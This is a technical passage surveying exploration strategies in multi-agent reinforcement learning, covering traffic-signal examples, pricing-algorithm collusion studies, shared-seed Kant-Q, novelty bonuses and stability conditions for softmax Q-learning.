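A schedule that ends at zero also assumes that the world will stay as it was during training. If roadworks make a signal's usual phase worse, the signal can learn this without exploring, because its estimate for that phase falls. But if a new lane makes a different phase better, a signal that never tries that phase won't find out. A floor keeps some exploration going:

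ε = max(ε_min, e^(−βt))

For a single learner, the cost of a floor is an occasional bad action. In a group, every agent's floor also adds noise to what the others learn. Noda (2013), in *Discusssion on Limitation of Simultaneous Multiagent Learning in Unstationary Environment*, derived a lower bound on the learning error when all agents explore at the same rate. In simplified form it is

A/ε + Bε + Cε²

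The first term is large when agents rarely sample the actions they don't prefer. The other two come from exploration by the rest of the group. For a world that drifts at random, Noda adds a fourth term that grows with how long agents collect experience, because older experience comes from a world that has since changed. The bound is lowest at some ε above zero, though some error remains there. If this ε is small, it is near √(A/B). Since B grows with the number of agents, larger groups will usually need a lower floor, other things being equal.

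Noda tested this with 100 agents that repeatedly chose among three resources with capacities of 100, 20 and 10. The reward for using a resource fell as it became more crowded, and the third capacity drifted randomly over 10,000 cycles. With an exploration rate (ε) of 0.001, the agents could not keep up with the drift. At 0.1, their exploration disturbed one another's learning. A rate of 0.01 came close to the best balance.

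The formulas explain why. At the lowest rate, each agent randomly tries a given resource about three times in the run, compared with 33 times at ε = 0.01 and 333 times at ε = 0.1. If 77 agents prefer the largest resource, matching its share of total capacity, the number using it typically differs from 77 by 0.3 at the lowest rate, 1.1 at ε = 0.01 and 5.4 at ε = 0.1. Noda compared plots and gave no error figures for the experiment, so 0.01 is only a rough optimum for this game.

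On the nine-signal grid, a floor of 0.01 means that at least one signal explores on 8.6% of steps, and each signal tries a particular non-greedy phase about once every 67 minutes. An operator can also calculate the floor from a limit on global exploration, using the inverse formula for ε. If the resulting interval between trials is too long to detect changes in traffic, the grid needs another source of information, such as a simulator that the operator keeps up to date.

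### The best rate can change as the team learns

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) studied agents that see every other agent's last move, choose a partner, and play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. The agents explored at a constant rate of 0.05 when playing and 0.1 when choosing a partner.

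Over 14 runs, the agents first learned to defect, then to seek out cooperative partners and exploit them, and then to punish exploiters. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions were cooperative, and many agents were playing tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). With random pairing, cooperation never developed.

With a higher exploration rate, the group went through these stages faster but ended up with less cooperation and lower rewards. With a lower rate, the group failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. Anastassacos and colleagues explain that exploration helps a lone cooperator among defectors, because the defectors' random moves are sometimes cooperative, but hurts cooperators once everyone cooperates. Tit-for-tat probably makes this worse. At ε = 0.05, a cooperative agent defects by accident on one move in 40, and a tit-for-tat player that meets it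 next will defect in response.

The results suggest exploring a lot at first and much less once cooperation is established, but the study did not test such a schedule because each run kept its rates fixed. Setting a schedule in advance would also require predicting when cooperation will emerge. Nobody knows this for a new system, which is the main argument for a rate that adapts.

### A rate that adapts to the team

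In Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration*, each agent's rate depends on how well the team is coordinated. A neural network tries to predict agent i's action from what its teammates observe, and Lᵢ is its prediction error. Every few episodes, the agent's rate changes as follows:

εᵢ ← ε_low if Lᵢ is at or above a threshold

εᵢ ← min[εᵢ + (ε_high − ε_low)/λ, ε_high] otherwise

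If teammates' observations are poor predictors of the agent's actions, the method treats the team as uncoordinated and immediately cuts the agent's exploration rate to its minimum. If they predict the actions well, the rate rises towards its maximum in λ steps, so that the team can escape a mediocre routine. The maximum falls to the minimum near the end of training. Some single-agent methods do the reverse and explore less as the agent becomes surer of its environment.

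Zhang and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft II maps that most earlier methods had failed to win within two million steps. Changing only the value at which ε stopped falling greatly improved two standard methods on two of these maps. On the one map where the researchers tested the method's parts separately, adaptive rates combined with ordinary random actions brought most of the gain. The full method also trains a separate policy for each agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations. Adding these policies sped up learning, but results varied more between runs. Each setting had only five runs.

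In one of their training runs, the agent's exploration rate rose and fell several times. Around step 960,000 it peaked because the team had become well coordinated, and the share of test battles the team won dropped sharply. The win rate was highest at the end, when exploration was low. This rule therefore disrupts the team when it has started to work well. That is reasonable in a simulator, but users would notice the disruption in a live system, which would need a low ε_high or a rule that lowers exploration when the team is well coordinated.

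The prediction error can also be low both for a team whose members all follow the same bad routine and for one that already plays as well as possible, so the method may make both explore. The designer must also choose the two limits, the threshold, λ and the time between updates, which is more to tune than in a simple timetable.

Simpler adjustments may be enough. In *Rethinking Exploration and Experience Exploitation in Value-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Borzilov, Skrynnik and Panov (2025) adjusted ε-greedy according to the ratio of available joint actions to agents. They report that this change alone let a standard method match the leading ones.

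### Temperature and entropy in language-model teams

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and normally picks each token by softmax, so its sampling temperature is the same kind of setting as T. Even if the model picks its top-rated token 99% of the time, it will deviate at least once in about 95% of 300-token replies. If three agents each write such a reply, the chance that none deviates is about 1 in 8,000. Most of these deviations change only the wording, so it is more useful to count how often a different sample changes a decision, such as which answer the agent gives or which action it takes.

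Training can reduce exploration even when the temperature stays fixed. Rewarding a reply raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives, so the entropy of the model's choices tends to fall. The effect resembles a decaying exploration schedule whose speed depends on the learning rate and the rewards. When a team of models trains together, each model's replies become easier for the others to learn from, but the team may stop trying other ways to divide the work.

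Raising the temperature after training only partly restores alternatives that training has made rare. If training has reduced an alternative token to 0.1% against 99.9% for the favourite, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises it to about 3%. But it also makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the reply, including where they are errors. An entropy bonus during training can keep useful alternatives from becoming rare. To check for lost alternatives, an operator can sample the team's decisions repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks and record both the entropy and the number of different decisions.

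### Pricing algorithms: customers pay for the schedule

When competing sellers let learning programs set their prices, the exploration schedule affects what customers pay. Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms whose Q-learning programs each chose among 15 prices in every period, after seeing both firms' previous prices. Each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist's margin over cost would be roughly twice as large.

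The researchers lowered exploration exponentially and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. In the combination they studied most closely, with α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the firms gained on average 85% of the extra profit that a full monopoly would bring. This average ranged from 70% to 90% across all combinations. When both programs settled on the same constant price, it was most often 1.78, about 21% above the competitive level.

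To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price about 13%, from 1.78, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. As a control, the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which made it impossible for them to punish a price cut, and most of the extra profit disappeared.

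Other researchers, including Abada and Lambin, attribute the seemingly collusive high prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated strategies (as summarised in *Learning to Charge More*, 2025). *Learning to Charge More* distinguishes genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs with enough ε-greedy exploration show no collusion.

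A simple shortage of exploration doesn't explain the results of Calvano and colleagues. With three firms, the programs captured 64% of the monopoly gain. This rose to about 75% when the researchers slowed the decay of the exploration rate, so that the programs explored more, and lowered the learning rate to match. The programs were also more likely to be playing a best response to each other after exploring more. A long period of exploration that eventually ends seems to give them time to learn punishments and then lets them rely on each other's behaviour.

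Exploration that never ends can raise prices when competing firms use learning programs to set them. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) simulated two firms that each chose a constant exploration rate for a program with no memory of past prices. The simulations covered 1,600 pairs of rates, with 50 runs of two million periods for each pair. Prices were highest at moderate rates. The increase disappeared at high rates and when only one program explored.

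Conjeaud then asked which exploration rates the firms would choose for themselves. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma, the program that explored more learned sooner that defecting was profitable, and it earned more at its partner's expense until the partner learned to defect too. Each firm therefore has a reason to explore more than its rival. Both end up exploring more than would maximise their joint profit, which weakens collusion without eliminating it. Conjeaud proves that whenever neither firm wants to change its rate, both earn more than under ordinary competition. The proof assumes that firms care only about long-run average profit and that the programs begin with varied value estimates, as they might after an earlier period of exploration.

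These programs cannot punish a particular price cut, so their high prices are not collusion in the sense used by Calvano and colleagues. Customers pay more in either case. More exploration should remove high prices that result from failing to find profitable cuts, but punishment strategies can persist or even improve with more exploration.

The newest reply, Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), finds both kinds of outcome. Frick simulated two firms using soft actor-critic, which learns with an entropy bonus and can set any price rather than choosing from a list. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a firm could gain by cutting its price, but typically only by hundredths of a percent. A gain that small would be hard for a learning program to detect and hardly worth pursuing for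 a firm.

Frick's programs could also reach collusion within 50,000 periods. With one price change a minute, that is about five weeks. Calvano and colleagues' sessions took about 850,000 periods at a typical setting, or more than a year and a half at the same pace. For this reason, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) considers Q-learning too slow to learn in a live market. A firm is more likely to train such a program in a simulator, where exploration costs nothing, and release it afterwards. Customers would then see only the strategy that the exploration schedule produced, not the random prices of early training.

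Pricing programs that learn to charge high prices in training may not keep doing so when firms deploy them. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes earlier work in which prices fell to competitive levels once the programs faced opponents they had not trained with. The simulated programs may also differ from the software that firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing, although *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* cites a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning.

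Evidence from real markets is consistent with the concern but can't identify the cause. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The data cover margins, but not how the software explored or whether it had learned to punish price cuts.

An auditor with access to the software could test for both. The auditor can freeze one program's policy, force the other to cut its price, and see whether the frozen program punishes the cut. Training a new program against the frozen one then shows whether undercutting would have increased profit. If so, the firm can retrain with a slower decay in the exploration rate, or a higher minimum rate, and see whether prices fall. If not, changing the exploration schedule may leave customers paying the same high price.

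## Choosing between independent, synchronised and alternating exploration

Ten traffic signals that each explore on 5% of steps can arrange that exploration in different ways. Under independent exploration, each signal decides for itself. Under synchronised exploration, all ten explore on the same steps. Under alternating exploration, they take turns, so no two ever explore together. Each signal explores equally often in all three designs, but the group figures differ widely:

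| Per step, n = 10 and ε = 0.05 | Independent | Synchronised | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one explores (ψ) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Two or more explore | 0.086 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All ten explore | 10⁻¹³ | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average number exploring | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the alternating design, the signal whose turn it is explores with probability nε, here 0.5, and the others follow their greedy policies. This probability can't exceed 1, so ε can be at most 1/n. With 100 signals, each can therefore explore on at most 1% of steps.

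### What users notice

Over an hour of 720 steps, independent exploration affects about 289 steps, usually at a single junction. Alternating exploration affects 360 steps, always at a single junction. Synchronised exploration affects only 36 steps, but on each of them every signal in the district picks its phase at random.

At ε = 0.01, the driver who passes three signals in 20 steps has a 0.45 chance of meeting any exploration if the signals explore independently. Synchronising cuts that chance to 0.18, but when the driver does meet exploration, all three signals are exploring at once. Alternating leaves the chance almost unchanged at 0.46.

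Which design is worse depends on how the total delay grows with the number of signals exploring together. If each one adds the same delay, the designs cause the same delay on average. If a single deviation breaks a green wave and further ones add little, the delay is roughly proportional to ψ, and synchronised exploration causes an eighth as much delay as independent exploration. But if queues from neighbouring junctions block each other, the delay may grow with the square of the number exploring. The average of that square is 0.5 for alternating signals, 0.725 for independent ones and 5 for synchronised ones. An operator can test which case applies by having one, two, five and ten signals explore together in a simulator and comparing the delays.

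Alternation also concentrates exploration at one junction at a time, and each turn needs to last long enough for the queues it causes to clear. With ten-minute turns, each signal would draw a random phase on about 60 of the 120 steps in its turn, which nearby drivers would notice, and then none for an hour and a half.

### What the agents can learn

The designs also differ in which improvements the agents can find. The table shows this for the climbing game, where (a, a) pays 11, (b, b) pays 7 and (c, c) pays 5. The results hold when both agents use plain Q-learning with a low learning rate, so that their estimates settle near the average reward, and when alternating agents update their estimates only on their own turn.

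| Design | Agents start at (a, a) | Agents start at (c, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Stay if ε is below 0.52 | Move to (b, b) if ε is below about 0.08 |
| Synchronised | Stay if ε is below 0.69 | Stay |
| Alternating | Stay at any permitted ε | Move to (b, b) |

An alternating agent always learns against partners that follow their greedy policies, so it measures exactly what it would gain by changing its own action. It loses no information about neglected actions by skipping updates on other agents' turns, because it tries those actions only on its own turn. But only one agent can change its action at a time, so the agents stop at (b, b) and never try (a, a).

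Synchronised agents have the opposite problem, because they test alternatives only while their partners act at random. Against a random partner, b looks far worse than c, so the first agent never discovers that b would earn 6 against a partner that plays c. But the pair draws (a, a) on one step in 180 at ε = 0.05, compared with one in 3,600 under independent exploration. Plain Q-learning gains little from these draws because it averages them with the penalties. Distributed Q-learning needs only one of them because it keeps the best reward it has received. Synchronised exploration therefore suits optimistic learning rules, at least where rewards are not noisy.

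### Synchronised ε-greedy

In *Emergent Correlated Equilibrium through Synchronized Exploration*, Beliaev, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the synchronised design with two deep Q-learners. With probability ε, both agents explore, each picking its own random action, so their actions may differ. Otherwise, both follow their policies.

The test game was chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or to back down. If both back down, each receives 6. If only one dares, that player receives 7 and the other receives 2. If both dare, neither receives anything. When each player sticks to one action, the only equilibria have one player dare and the other back down, for a combined payoff of 9.

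The players can do better with a correlated equilibrium, in which each receives a private recommendation and neither gains by ignoring it. Half the time, both are told to back down. Otherwise, one player, chosen at random, is told to dare and the other to back down. This raises the average total to 10.5. However, the incentive to comply is weak, because a player told to back down expects 4.67 whether it obeys or not. The agents also receive each recommendation as a 0 or a 1 with no built-in meaning, so they have to learn how to respond to it.

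With independent ε-greedy exploration, the deep Q-learners settled on one player daring and the other backing down, as did two policy-gradient methods. The Q-learners reached the correlated equilibrium when their exploration was synchronised. Beliaev and colleagues attribute this to the agents being more likely to try the required actions together. At ε = 0.05, for example, synchronising exploration makes any particular pair of exploratory actions 20 times as frequent.

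The advantage did not carry over to a slightly larger game. In Grandmas' Cookies, two children on a 3×3 grid must walk to a house before choosing whether to eat, and they receive the same kind of recommendation. No method reached the correlated equilibrium, and the agents ignored the recommendations even with synchronised exploration. Beliaev and colleagues point out that nothing directly rewards an agent for connecting its actions to the recommendations.

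Synchronising only when agents explore also helps less as the group grows. Ten agents with eight actions each have about a billion joint actions, so at ε = 0.05 they would draw any particular joint action about once in 21 billion steps. To reach a specific combination, a large group has to coordinate which actions it draws as well as when it explores.

### Sharing the draw as well: Kant-Q

The shared exploration that Bharadwaj and colleagues use in their fishery does both. Their method, Kant-Q, looks for a Kantian equilibrium, which is the action that each agent would want every agent to take. Training works as follows:

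1. Before training, the agents agree on a random seed, and each starts its own copy of the same random number generator.
2. At every step, each agent draws its action from its generator. The generators are identical, so all agents take the same action without exchanging messages.
3. Each agent receives a match bit, which is 1 if all the actions were the same and 0 otherwise.
4. If the bit is 1, the agent updates its estimate of what happens when everyone takes that action. If the bit is 0, it changes nothing.
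5. After a fixed number of steps, exploration ends and every agent acts greedily.

This removes the usual problem for independent learners, whose targets shift as the other agents learn. On a matched step, the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the common action, as if a single agent had chosen for everyone. The other agents' learning can affect how often an estimate changes, but not the value it approaches. The usual convergence proof for a single Q-learner therefore applies, and Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all agents' tables approach the same values.

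The same proof covers independent exploration in principle, but agents then match on an action that none of them prefers only with probability (ε/m)ᴺ. With a shared seed, they match at every step, so for a given underlying problem, the proven bound on training time grows only with powers of the logarithm of the number of agents.

In the fishery, a full lake holds 20 tons of fish per agent. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. Every agent can therefore sustainably catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons a year. The results below are averages over five runs, each with a million training steps followed by a year of greedy play from a full lake.

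| Agents | Method | Months the lake lasted | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 |
| 5 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 5.4 | 50 |
| 5 | Q-learning on own catch | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | Q-learning on average catch, ε = 0.1 | 12 | 113 |
| 5 | Q-learning on average catch, ε = 0.5 | 12 | 2 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 |
| 200 | Kant-Q, independent exploration | 1 | 20 |
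| 200 | Q-learning on own catch | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | Q-learning on average catch, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| 200 | Q-learning on average catch, ε = 0.5 | 5.4 | 48 |

The shared Kant-Q runs explored at every step and the independent runs at ε = 0.5, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference in rates can't explain the result. Five independent agents that always acted at random would all choose a given catch about 30 times in a million steps, or about three times for each state of the lake. With a shared seed, they would all choose it about 125,000 times.

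With only two agents and two actions, a shared seed is unnecessary. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kant-Q learned to cooperate with independent exploration at ε = 0.5, while ordinary independent Q-learners learned to defect.

Heavy exploration can also teach agents policies that are too cautious once exploration stops. At ε = 0.5, five of the learners trained on the average catch learned to take almost nothing. A random request averages 21.25 tons, so random requests alone contribute 10.6 tons per agent each month, which is more than the lake can sustain, and the best greedy request is zero. At ε = 0.3, random requests contribute about 6.4 tons, which leaves room for greedy requests of 5.2 tons, the amount the agents requested from a full lake. These policies suited a lake that exploration was depleting, so an operator who trains with a high ε and releases with ε = 0 should check whether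 the agents request too little.

Kant-Q requires a symmetric game, which rules it out for many systems. All agents need the same actions, the same view of the state and the same reward when they act alike. Two robots that should serve different aisles, or two signals that need different phases, have no good common action. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that Kant-Q suits fleets of identical agents that draw on a shared resource.

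Kant-Q also offers no protection against an agent that doesn't follow it, since it neither detects nor punishes defectors. If one fishing boat always requests 50 tons, all the boats' actions match only when the others request 50 too. The others therefore learn nothing about smaller catches, and their final choice depends on their random starting values. An honest agent whose random number generator is out of sync does less harm. It still matches the others by chance on about one step in eight, so learning is slower but the estimates stay correct.

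Finally, during shared exploration every agent acts completely at random. Four of the eight catch sizes would empty even a full lake in a month. Emptying the lake is acceptable in a simulator, so the method suits systems that finish exploring before release.

### Holding policies fixed for a whole phase

Agents that need different actions can still coordinate the timing of their policy changes. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) divides learning into long phases that start and end at the same time for all agents. During a phase, each agent follows a fixed policy, apart from occasional random actions, and uses Q-learning to estimate action values. These estimates become reliable because no agent's policy changes during the phase.

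Between phases, each agent adds up the estimated long-run cost of its policy over all states and compares the total with the lowest total from recent phases. If the total is close to that minimum, the agent keeps its policy or moves to a better reply to what the others are doing, and only rarely switches to a random policy. Otherwise, random switches are much more likely. The agents therefore leave poor joint policies sooner than good ones. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that when all agents prefer the same joint policies, the long-run probability of playing an optimal one can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. This requires that phases are long enough, that agents compare totals over enough recent phases, and that random switches from good policies are rare enough.

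Agents that change policy simultaneously can still fail to coordinate. Suppose one signal on the avenue favours eastbound traffic and its neighbour favours westbound. During the phase, each learns that matching the other would be better. If both then switch, they are still mismatched, and they can repeat this indefinitely. In the method's usual form, an agent that would do better by switching keeps its old policy with some probability. If that probability is one half, there is a 50% chance after each phase that exactly one signal switches, which ends the mismatch. The signals could also take turns to change, but Yongacoglu and colleagues note that this explicit coordination may not be feasible in a decentralised system.

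Simulations covered four versions of the method in a game with two agents, two states and two actions. When satisfied agents switched at random with probability 0.05 after each phase, the joint policy was optimal 24% to 65% of the time, depending on the version. At a probability of 0.001, it was optimal 91% to 98% of the time.

This design keeps the policy fixed for long periods and lets it change only on known dates, when an operator can run tests. However, learning is slow. One version used phases of 10,000 steps, or about 14 hours for traffic signals that decide every five seconds. With a probability of 0.001 per phase, a satisfied signal would try a random policy about once every 19 months. The number of policies is a greater obstacle. Each agent in the simulation had only four to choose from, but a controller that picks one of eight signal phases in each of just ten traffic states has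 more than a billion, so a random switch would almost never find a good one.

The phases also have to start together. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) studies agents that set their own phase lengths, so one agent may change policy in the middle of another's phase. A learning rate that shrinks with each visit then makes the agent slow to replace outdated information. If an estimate is a plain average of 1,000 observations, replacing 90% of the old information takes 9,000 more, compared with 22 at a constant learning rate of 0.1. The unsynchronised method therefore uses a constant rate.

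### How few phases are enough?

Long phases mean fewer changes for users, but agents that revise their exploration too rarely may never reach the situations they need to learn about. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) proves how severe this problem can be in a simpler setting. The agents explore separate copies of the same environment, such as parallel runs of a simulator, then pool their data after each phase and receive new policies for the next. They aim to learn how the environment works well enough to plan for any reward.

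The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock. An episode has H steps, and at each step only one of A actions keeps the agent on the correct path. After any other action, the agent can't return to the path in that episode. If m agents explore without knowing the combination, on average m/Aʰ of them are still on the path after h steps. With eight actions and 512 agents, an average of one agent gets the first three steps right. In the next phase, all 512 agents can repeat those steps and search for the next ones, so a 20-step combination takes about seven phases.

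A single phase would need on the order of 8¹⁹ agents, or about 10¹⁷. More generally, with ρ phases the number of agents must grow at least as fast as

A^((H − 1)/ρ) / ρ

Barnea and colleagues give an algorithm that uses H phases and needs a number of agents only polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and H. It learns one step of the episode per phase and sends agents towards every state they can reach often enough. The change between the two regimes is gradual, since halving the number of phases multiplies the required number of agents by roughly A.

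The polynomial is still too large to guide how many simulators to use. For ten states, 20 steps and eight actions, its main term exceeds 10¹⁴, and the required accuracy raises it further. The result does show that parallel runs can't fully replace revising the exploration policies between rounds. But its agents never interact, so it doesn't establish how many phases a group needs when its members also disturb each other.

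### Rewarding new joint situations

Changing the timing of exploration still leaves agents choosing actions at random. A novelty bonus can direct them towards unfamiliar situations instead, but a separate bonus for each agent may fail to reward new combinations of the agents' situations. Suppose two agents can each stand in 40 positions. Each soon visits all 40 and its bonus disappears, but the pair may not have tried most of the 1,600 combinations of positions.

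Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents one shared bonus for the novelty of their combined observations. They calculate it by multiplying how much less familiar the new situation is than the previous one, judged over all of training, by how different it is from earlier situations in the same episode. Computing the bonus requires central access to every agent's observations during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own.

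In a four-agent game with a narrow peak of high reward and a wide plateau of mediocre reward, agents with the joint bonus found the peak in 8 of 11 runs. Agents without a bonus found it in 2, and agents with individual bonuses never did. When the team instead had to push a box to a target, joint and individual bonuses worked about equally well, because one agent could push the box alone. The joint bonus therefore helps mainly when success requires several agents to do something new together.

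Later methods assign credit for exploration differently. *MIR* (2025) adds a reward for the novelty of what an agent's teammates observe. *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) combines a bonus for new joint states with one for the entropy of the joint policy, so that robots moving in formation don't settle for overly cautious routes. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) argues that individual novelty rewards often make agents explore the same things, and instead rewards each agent for its own contribution to the group's exploration.

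Agents can also earn rewards for influencing each other. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four agents. They could consume goods for an immediate reward or explore, which eventually raised everyone's production. Exploring was certain to succeed only if at least two agents did it at the same step. The agents exchanged messages. In the most successful version, an agent earned more when its message changed a teammate's behaviour and the teammate then received a reward or reached a new situation.

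Over 600 test episodes, this version had the highest total return and varied much less than the others. Agents with only individual curiosity bonuses ranked below those trained with the influence methods, and agents without any bonus did worst. But agents trained with the influence methods explored in pairs only slightly more often than agents with individual bonuses, and no method got three or more agents to explore together. The evidence comes from one small task and three training runs per method.

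A novelty bonus can also disrupt coordination in a team that already works well. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) notes this risk for agents that seek novelty independently and therefore constrains their exploration. Operators of a running system should therefore watch team performance while the bonus is active, even if agents are encountering more new situations as intended.

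### Exploring where value estimates disagree

Another approach is to explore where coordination seems to matter. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent five value networks with different starting values and different samples of experience. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest

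average estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates

where β sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose one action has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. With β = 1, their scores are 4.5 and 6, so the agent tries the second.

Disagreement between the networks is useful in a group because it tends to be high where the result depends on what others do. If two robots have to lift a heavy object together, lifting sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so networks trained on different samples produce different estimates. If a robot is walking across an empty room, its teammates' actions make little difference and the networks' estimates are similar. In a foraging task, Schäfer and colleagues observed that disagreement about picking up food rose when the agents began to cooperate occasionally. In the most successful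 team, it fell again once they cooperated reliably, so the agents explored less as they learned, without a schedule.

The method, EMAX, improved the final scores of independent deep Q-learners by 60% on average across 21 tasks with a shared reward. It improved the scores of VDN and QMIX, two methods that combine the agents' values into a team value, by 47% and 538%. The gain for QMIX is so large partly because QMIX without EMAX scored nothing in several tasks. On 11 tasks with individual rewards, EMAX almost tripled the scores of independent learners.

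Exploration accounts for only part of these gains. EMAX also averages the five networks to calculate learning targets, which makes training steadier, and chooses actions by majority vote among them during evaluation. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced only the exploration rule with ε-greedy in one task, performance clearly fell. Training five networks takes a lot of computation, but larger single networks with a similar computing budget did much worse. Using eight networks instead of five did not improve results further and sometimes lowered the score.

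As with softmax, an operator has to measure joint exploration from logs. It may happen often, because agents that learn from similar experience may become uncertain in the same situations. The vote makes release simpler because it contains no bonus for disagreement, so the operator can freeze the networks and test the policy that users will encounter.

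## Checking whether joint learning settles, cycles or becomes chaotic

A system that keeps learning may approach a stable joint policy, cycle through the same policies, or keep changing without ever repeating itself. In small games, researchers can often predict which will happen from the rewards, the temperature and the number of agents that affect one another. To do this, they replace the step-by-step learning with an equation for its average course.

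### An equation for joint learning

Suppose each agent chooses by softmax at temperature T in a game with one state. The Q-learning dynamics describe how the probability xᵢ of each action changes:

(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = (rᵢ − r̄) + T Σⱼ xⱼ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the average reward for action i, given what the other agents are currently doing, and r̄ is the agent's average reward over all its actions. The reward term makes an action more frequent if it earns more than r̄. The exploration term pulls the probabilities towards an even split. For example, if the agent chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and T = 1, the exploration term is −0.22 for the common action and +1.98 for the rare one.

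For two actions, the equation becomes simpler if z is the logarithm of their ratio, ln(x₁/x₂):

dz/dt = (r₁ − r₂) − Tz

An agent's action probabilities stop changing when z, the log-odds of choosing action 1 over action 2, equals (r₁ − r₂)/T, where r₁ and r₂ are the actions' rewards and T is the exploration temperature. At T = 1, an agent keeps choosing one action 90% of the time only if that action's reward is about 2.2 higher than the other's.

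A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a joint policy at which every agent's probabilities have stopped moving at the same time. Each agent then plays

xᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/T)

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each agent chooses actions by the softmax formula, with rewards calculated against the other agents' equilibrium policies. As the temperature T approaches zero, a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium. At very high T, every agent chooses almost evenly among its actions.

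A game can have several of these equilibria. In the avenue game, where two signals score 10 for matching and 0 for a mismatch, there are three at T = 4. In the first, both signals choose eastbound 86% of the time. In the second, both choose westbound 86% of the time, and in the third, both choose each direction half the time. The even split is unstable, because if one signal chooses eastbound slightly more often, the other gains by doing the same. From T = 5 upwards, only the even split remains, and it is stable. The pair then always settles, but the signals match only half the time.

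### How much exploration guarantees a single outcome

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give a condition that works for any network of agents playing a one-state game. Let the influence bound be the largest amount by which one neighbour's change of action can alter the reward for any of an agent's own actions. The Q-learning dynamics converge to a single QRE from any starting point if, for every agent,

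temperature > influence bound × number of neighbours

*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), by the same group, outlines the proof. It separates the effect of exploration from the effect of the agents' rewards on one another and shows that exploration has the stronger effect. Intuitively, an agent with a high temperature reacts only weakly to a change in its rewards. Above the threshold, each reaction is smaller than the change that caused it, so a disturbance fades as it passes from agent to agent.

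The table uses an influence bound of 1. The last column gives the probability of choosing the better of two actions when it earns 1 more than the other and the temperature is at the threshold.

| Network | Neighbours | Temperature must exceed | Probability of better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of any size | 2 | 2 | 62.2% |
| Centre of a 3×3 grid | 4 | 4 | 56.2% |
| 10 agents, all connected | 9 | 9 | 52.8% |
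| 50 agents, all connected | 49 | 49 | 50.5% |

Agents on a ring therefore lose little in exchange for the guarantee, but 50 fully connected agents have to choose almost at random to get it. The loss is smaller if advantages add up across neighbours. An action that earns 1 more against each of 49 neighbours has a total advantage of 49, and an agent at T = 49 picks it 73% of the time.

Agents with fewer neighbours can use lower temperatures. If each signal's reward depends only on its own queue and its neighbours' actions, a corner signal on the 3×3 grid needs half the temperature of the central one. If all nine signals train on the summed reward of the grid, each effectively has eight neighbours, because the actions of all the others affect its reward.

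The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the avenue game, the influence bound is 10 and each signal has one neighbour, so the guarantee applies only above T = 10, twice the temperature at which the other equilibria disappear. Hussain and colleagues also give a version of the condition based on how far neighbours' interests coincide. If every pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game, in which one's gain is the other's loss, the guarantee holds at any temperature above zero.

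In simulations of two games based on rock-paper-scissors, the lowest temperature at which learning settled followed the predicted pattern. It stayed the same as a ring of agents grew, but rose in proportion to the number of agents in fully connected networks.

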